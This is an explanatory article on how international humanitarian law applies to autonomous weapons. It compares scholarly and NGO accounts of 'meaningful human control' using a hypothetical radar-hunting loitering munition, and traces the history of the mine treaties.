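# Human control over autonomous weapons: what it means and why the law of war does not specify it

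## Autonomous weapons and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom and what they may attack. IHL has no general rule that a human must control a weapon. Many governments and lawyers hold that its rules on attack make sense only if a human controls the weapon, but they disagree about what "control" involves. Others hold that a state may use any weapon whose effects stay within the rules, however little a human is involved in each strike.

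Since 2017, states have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the parties gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

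### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and assists the victims of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by how they operate. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, reissued in 2026, a person first activates the weapon, and sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. If the readings fit a target profile, which is a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force without anyone having to approve the strike.

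The user of an autonomous weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A soldier who fires a rifle picks a particular person at a particular moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon picks a description, an area and a period of time, and what the weapon strikes depends on what turns up there. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine with a pressure plate fits the definition, and its target profile is a weight.

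Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it in the policies of the United States Department of Defense and in the writings of campaigners against such weapons. Under the American version, a weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator's input is autonomous even if the operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad for most purposes, since it puts landmines, missile interceptors and the most sophisticated armed drones into one class. But narrower definitions have a worse fault. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it announce that it had no autonomous weapons. Other narrow definitions count only systems that can alter their own programming in the field. Lundgren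 and Wood object that no state could test such a system well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition settles whether autonomous weapons are lawful before anyone has argued the question. Under the broad definition, both sides must at least say what they think of weapons that already exist.

The GGE adopted its own characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reports in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text largely follows the American definition but covers only lethal systems, meaning those capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of that session, the chair put two understandings on record. The first was that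 the text applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that the text covers a system that chooses its own targets within a category. He contrasted such a category with a group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are in service. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, fast-firing guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot at them when a crew would have no time to aim. Active protection systems defend tanks in a similar way. Some loitering munitions are also autonomous. These small uncrewed aircraft have a built-in warhead and circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. Mines are the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and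 similar objects, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The ICRC says the other limits are loosening too, as armed forces invest in swarms, AI for targeting and autonomous weapons for offensive use. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but this remains unproven.

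Much of what the press calls a "killer robot" falls outside the definition, which depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target and applies the force. A remotely piloted drone falls outside it, however far away the pilot is, because the pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. This is true even if the drone steers itself or stays locked on a vehicle that an operator has already marked. Decision support systems, which are software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, are also excluded because a person still orders each strike, however hastily.

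### Where the rules come from

States make IHL by treaty and by custom. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Nearly all the detailed rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Most states are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, and the United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate reminding the GGE that his country is not a party. Customary international law is unwritten. It arises where states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. The central duties described below exist in both treaty and custom, so they also bind a state outside the Protocol, although it may dispute the exact wording of the customary version.

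Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack in the legal sense, just as bombing from an aircraft is.

### What the rules demand

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the principle, Article 51 protects civilians and Article 52 protects civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

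A military radar passes the first part of the test by its nature. A hill may pass because of its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping there, and a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it. The hotel no longer passes once the troops leave. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or who is defenceless because of a wound, is no longer a lawful target. If doubt remains about a person, or about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the Protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status.

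Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An army that shells a town without knowing where the enemy is in it breaks this rule, even if it does not intend to harm the inhabitants.

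**Proportionality** applies after the target has passed the test of distinction. Under Articles 51 and 57 an attacker may not strike a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what the attacker could reasonably foresee. It may therefore be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, or unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed equipment. An attacker might lawfully bomb a radar in an empty field but not the same radar beside a clinic, even though destroying it would bring much the same military advantage in both places.

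**Precautions in attack**, set out in Article 57, are the steps an attacker must take to make the other two duties effective. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty therefore grows with the attacker's means, since a force with a surveillance drone overhead can verify more than one with only a map.

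**Weapons review** takes place long before any attack. Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts the review itself, and no international body checks the result. The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use, while a commander must assess its use in a particular attack, so a weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. The ICRC adds that the reviewer of an autonomous weapon must be able to understand and predict what it will do, and that the weapon needs a new review if the way it selects targets changes, for instance through machine learning.

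### The letter and the spirit of a treaty

None of these articles contains the words "human control". Whether they still require it depends partly on whether lawyers may look beyond a treaty's letter, meaning its words, to its spirit. The spirit is a looser notion that includes the treaty's object and purpose and the assumptions its drafters relied on.

Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the standard rule for interpreting treaties. Interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of later agreements between the parties about its interpretation, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Court of Justice treats Article 31 as customary law, so it also guides the interpretation of treaties to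 which the Convention does not apply.

A treaty's words and purpose are thus read together. The purpose helps to decide what the words mean, but it cannot add a duty that the words do not support. Assumptions carry less weight, because Article 31 does not mention them. A lawyer who relies on one has to show that it is part of the context or the purpose, or that the words make no sense without it. Suppose a library requires readers to hand their books to the librarian by six o'clock. The rule plainly presupposes a librarian, but it does not require the library to employ one. If the library replaced its staff with a book chute, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had broken the rule, made it pointless or found another way of meeting it.

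### Rules that regulate and rules that constitute

Philosophers draw a distinction relevant to the same problem between regulative norms, which govern an activity that would exist without them, and constitutive norms, which make an activity what it is. The best-known version is in John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969).

Chess has both kinds of rule. A tournament may forbid talking, but players who talk throughout a game have behaved badly and still played chess. The rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes the game chess. Breaking it once is a mistake or cheating within the game, but if both players move the pieces wherever they like from start to finish, they are not playing chess, even if the final position looks like checkmate.

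If human control were constitutive of IHL, a person's judgement about an attack would be part of applying the rules on attack, as moving the pieces by the rules is part of playing chess. An armed force that left that judgement to a machine would no longer be applying IHL, even if every strike hit a lawful target.

### An example: the radar hunter

In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a loitering munition to search an area of 100 square kilometres for four hours. It will strike anything that matches the target profile of an air-defence radar, without anyone approving the strike. The crew can watch the munition and call it back only over a radio link, which the enemy may be able to jam.

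This is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's definition and the American one. It also chooses its own target within a category, and the GGE's chair said the new characterisation covers systems of that kind. The weapon is realistic, since the ICRC discusses loitering munitions that a force launches against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack. The ICRC accepts that the attacker may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of that attack as a whole.

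At the moment of release, the commander knows the target profile, the boundaries of the area, the time limit, the sensor's test record, and whatever intelligence there is about who lives in the area. An air-defence radar is also about as favourable a target as the law offers, since it is a military objective by nature and will not become a civilian object during the attack. But the commander does not know which radar the munition will find, or whether it will find one. A civilian radar might resemble the profile closely enough to trigger a strike. A mobile radar that was in open country at the start might have moved by the third hour to a street where people are queuing for water, and the munition cannot detect them because it only compares signals with a profile.

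## What "human control" means

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the rule on weapons review, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and has published papers on the subject since 2013. *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (Article 36, 2016) bases the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

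Few people who write about the subject reject either premise, but they disagree about what else control requires. This leads them to different answers even in quite ordinary cases. For example, the radar-hunting munition described earlier is under meaningful human control on some accounts but not on others.

### Control over each attack

Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, set out what "meaningful human control" involves in a paper for a meeting of CCW states in April 2016. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016) begins with technology in general and lists what gives its users more control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. By "transparent" they mean that its actual operators, rather than ideal users in a laboratory, can find out what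 it is doing and why. Users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person should start the process while that information is still current, and there should be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people should answer for what happens, including people in the organisations that produced the system.

The timely intervention that Roff and Moyes require can come from a person or from another system or process, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also treat control as a matter of degree and consider where to draw the line a political question.

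Article 36 ties these conditions to the legal term "attack". It wants a human judgement about each attack, so that a machine cannot start a new attack before a person has assessed it. It accepts that a single attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, but fears that armed forces will stretch the term until one judgement at the start covers a whole region for a whole day. Area and time are therefore central to its account. If two places are equally complex, a weapon that searches a larger area, or searches for longer, is harder to predict and so less under control. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

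In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) (2016) also demand control over individual attacks, not just over operations as a whole. They believe that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control. But they define those weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so whether the ban would cover a particular weapon depends on what "meaningful human control" means.

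The radar hunter does badly by Article 36's standard. The commander understands the weapon and the purpose of the strike, but information about the area becomes outdated over the hours, and the enemy may jam the link needed to intervene. Article 36 doesn't specify how many kilometres or hours make control no longer meaningful. It does say that a machine cannot set its own military objective without human authorisation, and this commander has authorised attacks on a type of object, not on a particular radar. If a scout had just seen a radar in one valley and the commander released the same munition over that valley for ten minutes, the commander would have judged a specific objective using recent information.

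Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, propose a less demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The people who use a weapon must make an informed and conscious decision to do so, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its users properly trained, so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre based these conditions partly on how armed forces already use weapons, many of which nobody can call back after launch. None of the conditions requires anyone to be able to intervene. The commander of the radar hunter can therefore meet them before take-off, given a well-tested munition and good intelligence that the area contains no civilians or civilian radars. If the intelligence is poor, the commander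 does not meet them, and the obvious remedy is to gather more intelligence or search a smaller area.

### Reasons, roles and levels

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, adapt a theory of control from the philosophy of free will. Under that theory, developed by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and comes from a process that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a whole system of people and machines. Their first condition, **tracking**, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The second, **tracing**, is that every outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of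 design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

A queue of civilians beside a radar is a reason to hold fire, but the munition cannot detect the queue and will strike anyway. The system therefore fails the tracking condition there, unless the crew can see the queue and still has a working link to the munition. The same munition may meet the condition over empty desert, where the reasons it cannot detect do not arise. It meets the tracing condition in both places as long as the commander understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them. It follows that a more sophisticated munition that recognised the queue and turned away would be under more human control than the present one, even if nobody could contact it.

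Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, would find that inadequate. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), they derive what control requires from three roles they reserve for people. As a fail-safe, a human stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. A human also bears accountability, so that a court can convict someone if the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. And as a moral agent, a human makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

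A human fail-safe can be useful even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because the weapon may still make an error that any soldier would have caught. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) cites image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers set out to fool them. To catch such an error in time, the operator needs to see what the system is responding to and why it proposes a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that engineers cannot yet build this transparency into the more advanced learning systems.

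How much control the three roles demand depends on the weapon and the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale that they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
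5. A program selects and engages targets within a mission that a person defined at activation, with no further involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons in particular settings. A system that only shoots down incoming shells and rockets could operate at level 4. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all count in favour of levels 1 and 2, because they make a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the user is really choosing the target. If someone fires a salvo of missiles at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini still count the attack as level 1.

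The radar hunter operates at level 4 while its link works and at level 5 when the enemy jams the link. Because it is an offensive loitering weapon, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a person to choose each radar. They discuss a real example, the Israeli Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, and they worry mainly about what the commander can know. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. An order to release the radar hunter reliably starts a search. It leads to the destruction of a military radar and nothing else only if the area is still as the commander pictured it, and the commander has less reason to believe this with every hour that passes.

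### Control before the weapon is released

Most of these accounts concentrate on the person who releases or supervises the weapon. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks this focus is too narrow. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she examines how armed forces choose targets in practice. Intelligence staff study a site, lawyers assess it, planners pick a munition and estimate the civilian harm, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot who then drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and relies on everyone else's work. If the pilot had to be the one in control, an ordinary bombing mission would lack human control. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control across the whole process.

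The Dutch government has defended a similar view, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may suit targets that planners have identified beforehand, but reject it for targets of opportunity, which no planner has examined. The radar hunter could attack either kind of target. If the staff have followed a particular radar for a week and are unsure only where it is parked tonight, they have already examined the target. If they only suspect that radars are nearby, they have controlled the type of target, the area and the hours, but nobody has examined the particular object the munition hits.

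In 2018 a contributor to the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, whose posts do not represent ICRC policy, traced control back even further, to the writing of the software. Under the heading "Autonomous control is human control", the contributor points out that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions written by people, and that these instructions determine whether and when it attacks. A commander who uses one instead of an ordinary weapon replaces a live human decision with a decision process that a person defined earlier. On this view, control is meaningful if the human or technical measures in place ensure that the operation goes as the commander intends and stays within the law. Those measures may or may not require someone to watch. The contributor thinks that those who want a human involved for other reasons, such as the dignity of the victims, should argue for that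 separately instead of calling it control.

The post usefully corrects talk of machines that "decide" to kill. Article 36 takes much the same view, that machines carry out a process and do not apply the law, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if only people can apply the law, programming a weapon to identify lawful targets gives up a task that belongs to people.

The post's basic sense of "control" is also too broad, because it covers every weapon that works as its makers intended. That includes the radar hunter and even a landmine, since somebody designed the pressure plate. The standard therefore depends on the word "meaningful", and the contributor admits that the operators of an autonomous weapon may be making only "broader, more policy-like decisions". One commenter asked how programmers could control what a weapon learns after they have finished with it. The contributor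 replied that developers would have to keep the learning within limits they had verified in advance, but left open whether each newly learned behaviour would need its own legal review. Another commenter questioned whether a programmer's choice of software architecture amounts to an assessment that a particular object is a military objective. For the radar hunter, at least, it does not, because the engineers who wrote the target profile decided what a radar looks like to the sensor without assessing the particular place where the weapon would strike.

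### Judgement and command

The United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control", and the two differ in meaning. Judgement is a person's assessment of whether and how to use force, whereas control is the power to affect what happens. A person can have one without the other. The commander of the radar hunter may assess the area carefully but have no influence over the munition ten minutes later, while a crew member with a perfect link can recall it at any moment without ever having thought about the strike. Article 36 calls for both, because a legal judgement is of little use unless someone can act on it.

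The GGE has also moved away from "meaningful human control" and now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues would rather drop "control" altogether. They cite Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. Under "mission command", which many Western armed forces profess to follow, commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the method to their subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous system as one of those subordinates. They argue that close control sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive and fails when the enemy jams the communications link.

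Devitt (2023) had earlier proposed a written form for such command in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander, helped by lawyers and technical experts, would set out what a system may and may not do while nobody can intervene. They would prepare with simulations that slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up long stretches in which little happens. The radar hunter could have such a directive, and its commander would then remain responsible for it even without radio contact. Devitt claims that a weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, but not that having one makes a weapon acceptable.

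Both proposals address a real difficulty, since nobody can steer a weapon that is out of contact or acts faster than a person can think. But the medical analogy is weak in an important way, because patients decide what doctors may do to their own bodies, whereas a commander who issues a directive is deciding the fate of other people.

The evidence that Hepworth and colleagues collect also shows a weakness in mission command. They find that mutual trust, one of its central principles, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital under orders to consult the commander about any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the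 vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour once it is under way, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working as it should. A munition that exceeded its limits in the same way could hit people before the commander responded.

### What to control, when, and how

Roff and Moyes ask what humans are supposed to control, which many definitions leave out. It could be the weapon, the attack or the effects, and people often control one without controlling the others. Gunners decide on an attack but cannot influence the shell once it has left the barrel. The crew of the radar hunter may be able to control the weapon by calling it back, but they cannot control who gets hurt if they cannot see the street. Horowitz and Scharre care most about the decision to attack, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the system's behaviour responds to human reasons.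 Human Rights Watch and IHRC quote a formula from Article 36 that covers nearly everything, including when, where and how people use a weapon, whom they use it against and what its effects are.

People can also exercise control at different stages. Engineers do so when they design the weapon, commanders when they activate it, and crews while it is in flight. More control at one stage can make up for less at another, up to a point. A well-tested sensor reduces the need to watch the weapon, and a short flight reduces the need to call it back. But testing cannot show who will be near the target on the day of an attack, and a crew with only a few seconds to act cannot fix a design flaw.

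A power to intervene also differs from a duty to judge. At level 4 of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the supervisor can intervene, but an attack can go ahead even if they never consider doing so. At level 3, no attack can happen until a person has approved the target. Judging each target takes time, which the crew of a ship under missile attack does not have. Intervening requires a communications link, which the enemy can jam. An armed force that promises "human control" has to decide whether it means the power or the duty before it can design the weapon or train the crew.

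Military writers often try to settle these matters by asking whether a human is "in the loop" (must approve each strike), "on the loop" (supervises and can stop a strike) or "out of the loop" (does neither). These labels describe a person's place in the procedure, but not what the person knows or how much time there is to think. Someone who approves every target a computer proposes, one every few seconds, is in the loop but is also the button-presser of Article 36's second premise. Someone on the loop may do no better. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, gets worse when a person's only job is to override choices the machine has already made.

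The labels can also change when nothing important has changed. Jamming would move the radar hunter from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" in mid-flight, although the commander's decision, the munition and the people on the ground would stay the same. People may also mean different loops, as the Dutch "wider loop" shows.

The British Brimstone missile shows how much depends on circumstances that the labels do not cover. In one mode it searches for targets inside a box an operator has marked on the ground, so nobody approves the particular target. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator needs good reason to believe the box contains targets, or the missile will be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. The Royal Air Force's own limits depended on the theatre of war. An earlier Brimstone that worked only autonomously did not fit the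 rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could select the target.

### Is the term empty?

Many critics say "meaningful" is too vague to be useful. Devitt calls its limits subjective and ambiguous. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, described it in 2019 as "little more than an empty box" before trying to define it. The vagueness matters in practice because a commander needs to know what the rule requires before releasing the weapon, and a court needs to know what the commander should have done.

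In *Evaluating Human Control*, Article 36 admits that "meaningful human control" is a placeholder. It argues that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states work out what control consists of. It prefers "meaningful" because "appropriate" ties the standard to the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" direct attention to outcomes instead of a general principle.

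This openness was useful at first because states could not agree where automation ends and autonomy begins, and the phrase let them discuss what people should do without first classifying the machines. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) convened a meeting on the concept in May 2014 and drew on it for its paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the CCW's 2014 expert meeting and at least 27 at the next one in 2015. Most of these states either supported requiring meaningful human control or wanted to explore the idea. Few proposals in this field have attracted so much interest in a year, but the figures come from campaigners for a ban and measure interest more than agreement, since some delegates spoke of "appropriate" or "effective"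 control and may have meant different things by it.

Some supporters have since tried to define meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020) describes a treaty proposal from November 2019 that groups its components by whether they concern the human decision, the technology or the operation.

Commanders already apply vague IHL terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" without a formula, so vagueness alone does not rule out human control as a legal standard. But lawyers agree that "excessive" compares civilian harm with military advantage, while there is no similar agreement about what to examine when judging human control. For the radar hunter, Amoroso and Tamburrini would check whether a person chooses the target, Horowitz and Scharre would check what the commander knew at release, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would check whether the system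 can respond to civilians. They could agree on all the facts and still reach different conclusions.

A treaty can work with an imprecise threshold, which practice and courts may sharpen over time. It would work much less well if its parties did not know whether the threshold applied to the weapon, the decision or the result. Article 36's reply is therefore a good defence of using the phrase to open negotiations, but not of putting it into a treaty without a definition. Article 36 does not propose that, and has asked states from the start to spell out the elements.

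## Why the treaties do not mention human control, and the case that they do not require it

The general treaties on the conduct of war neither define human control nor require it, which makes it harder to choose between these definitions. The nearest wording is in the treaties on mines, because their negotiators had to decide how to deal with a weapon that goes off with nobody there to fire it.

### A century of rules on mines

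The word "control" appears as early as 1907 in Hague Convention VIII, a treaty on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them. In the U.S. State Department's text, Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored mines of this type unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

Article 1 sets a time limit for an uncontrolled weapon, though at first sight it looks like a rule on human control. The treaty does not define "control", and the word can hardly mean control over what the mine hits. A drifting mine explodes against an enemy cruiser or a neutral fishing boat, whether or not the crew that laid it is watching. The crew can at most stay close, warn other ships off, and recover or sink the mine. Article 1 lets the mine stay live for up to an hour after even this limited control has ended.

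Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, but otherwise they may stay armed with nobody in control of them. Article 3 requires belligerents to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. The drafters evidently expected someone to watch a minefield, but a navy that stopped watching did not have to disarm the mines at once. It only had to warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

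The delegates knew these restrictions were not enough, and the preamble explains that they restricted automatic mines because they found it impossible at the time to forbid them. Article 12 committed the parties to reopen the question before the treaty's first seven years ended. Under Article 7, the treaty applies only if every party to the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, it has never been strictly applicable in any war since. The treaty also does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a passing ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the treaty influenced the customary law on sea mines.

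On land, the main text is the CCW's mines protocol, which states adopted in 1980 and tightened in 1996. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) defines a mine as a munition designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A separate category, "other devices", covers charges set off by hand, by remote control or by a timer. The protocol defines remote control as "control by commands from a distance", which describes how a charge is fired but sets no standard for a commander to meet. The general restrictions in Article 3 apply to both categories, so a charge that a soldier fires by radio must meet the same tests of distinction and proportionality as a mine with a pressure plate.

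Article 5 comes closer to requiring human involvement. It covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers place directly rather than scatter from aircraft or guns. If these mines do not destroy or deactivate themselves as a technical annex prescribes, an armed force may use them only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor to keep civilians out. The force may use mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees without the fence for up to 72 hours, if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area.

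These duties require soldiers to keep watch so that civilians stay out, but the soldiers do not decide which intruder sets off a mine. The protocol also waives the duty to keep watch if the mine destroys and deactivates itself as the annex requires, so a technical feature can replace a human guard.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ICRC contrasts these with command-detonated mines, which explode when someone chooses to fire them and which the ban does not cover. Soldiers can set up the American Claymore, a charge that throws steel balls in one direction, with either a hand-held trigger or a tripwire. The treaty prohibits it only with the tripwire, although the explosive and the fragments are the same in both cases. No other treaty in force distinguishes so sharply between a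 weapon that an operator sets off and one that its victim sets off.

Even so, the treaty does not prohibit victim activation as such. It permits mines that only a vehicle will set off, and no person fires those either. The preamble, reprinted by the National Academies Press, justifies the ban by the harm antipersonnel mines do, including severe consequences "for years after emplacement". Long-lasting harm does not explain the whole ban, because the treaty also prohibits mines that would have destroyed themselves within days. States may have doubted that the self-destruct mechanisms would work, or they may have objected to victim activation itself.

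In the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, however, states treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it, because a bomb that seeks out a tank does less indiscriminate damage than one that falls anywhere. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and the treaty bans most of them. The ICRC explains that a weapon can avoid the ban if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to "detect and engage a single target object" and able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which detect targets in this way, among the autonomous weapons already in service.

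### Whether special rules imply a general one

One could read these treaties as applying a single principle, that whoever deploys a weapon its victim will set off must limit where it works, for how long and against what. That principle would also cover autonomous weapons. Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes took a step toward this reading in a 2012 statement for Article 36, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook. They argued that armed forces can rarely use a weapon triggered by its victim's presence in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and they called for a ban on autonomous armed robots.

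The opposite reading is that states write such a rule when they want one. Before the 1996 amendments, the U.S. Senate had found serious deficiencies in the older mines protocol. It recorded the President's intention to negotiate self-destruct devices for all remotely delivered mines and limits on where armies could use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without such devices. The amended protocol contains both kinds of rule, although it requires self-destruction for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". The United Nations' status page for the treaty, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties. On this reading, negotiators who specified 72 hours and 90 degrees could easily have added a sentence on human control. Governments have discussed one for autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing on it.

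This second reading is weaker than it seems, because a special rule for mines does not show that no general rule exists. States evidently repeat general rules in treaties on particular weapons. *Amended Protocol II* also prohibits disproportionate use and requires feasible precautions, rules that Additional Protocol I had laid down almost twenty years earlier. But nobody can point to an earlier article on human control that states could have been repeating.

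The mine treaties count heavily against a strict version of the general rule. If IHL had always required a person to approve each strike, every sea mine and anti-vehicle mine would have been unlawful, and states would have had no reason to regulate them or to single out anti-personnel mines for a ban. The treaties are all consistent with a looser requirement, which a commander could meet by deciding where to lay the mines and how long they stay live. The ICRC offers these precedents as a baseline for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but adds that the new rules would have to take account of how those weapons work.

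### Why the drafters left it out

The most natural place for a general rule on human control would be Additional Protocol I. The ICRC consulted government experts on the text in 1971 and 1972, and a diplomatic conference negotiated it between 1974 and 1977. Apart from mines, booby traps and a few automatic defences, the weapons of the time needed a person to aim and fire them, so the delegates had no obvious reason to require human control. Older texts also assumed that fighters were human. The Lieber Code, which the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War, gives belligerent status to "a man" whom a government has armed and who has taken the soldier's oath.

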